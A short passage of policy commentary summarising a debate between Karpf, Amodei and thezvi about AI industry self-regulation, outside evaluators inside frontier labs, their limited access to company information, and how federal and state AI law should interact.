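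Karpf argues that the AI industry should not police itself, and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. Amodei agrees that self-regulation is not enough, and his answer relies heavily on outside evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's plan to let these evaluators monitor how much research AI does, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its compute.

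In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that in practice evaluators have not received everything employees can see, because companies want to protect their trade secrets. He also doubts that risk reports and audits would restrain a company determined to satisfy only the letter of the rules. Without access to a company's training schedule, an evaluator cannot tell whether it has kept to a waiting period.

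Amodei wants any federal law to leave most state laws in place and to preserve people's right to sue AI companies for negligence. State laws and lawsuits would help if a federal regulator were too weak, but they wouldn't stop one that abused its power. Fixed criteria for every company above the same capability threshold would leave less room for favoritism, especially if courts could quickly review the regulator's decisions. But those criteria would be slower to change when AI progress made the threshold obsolete.
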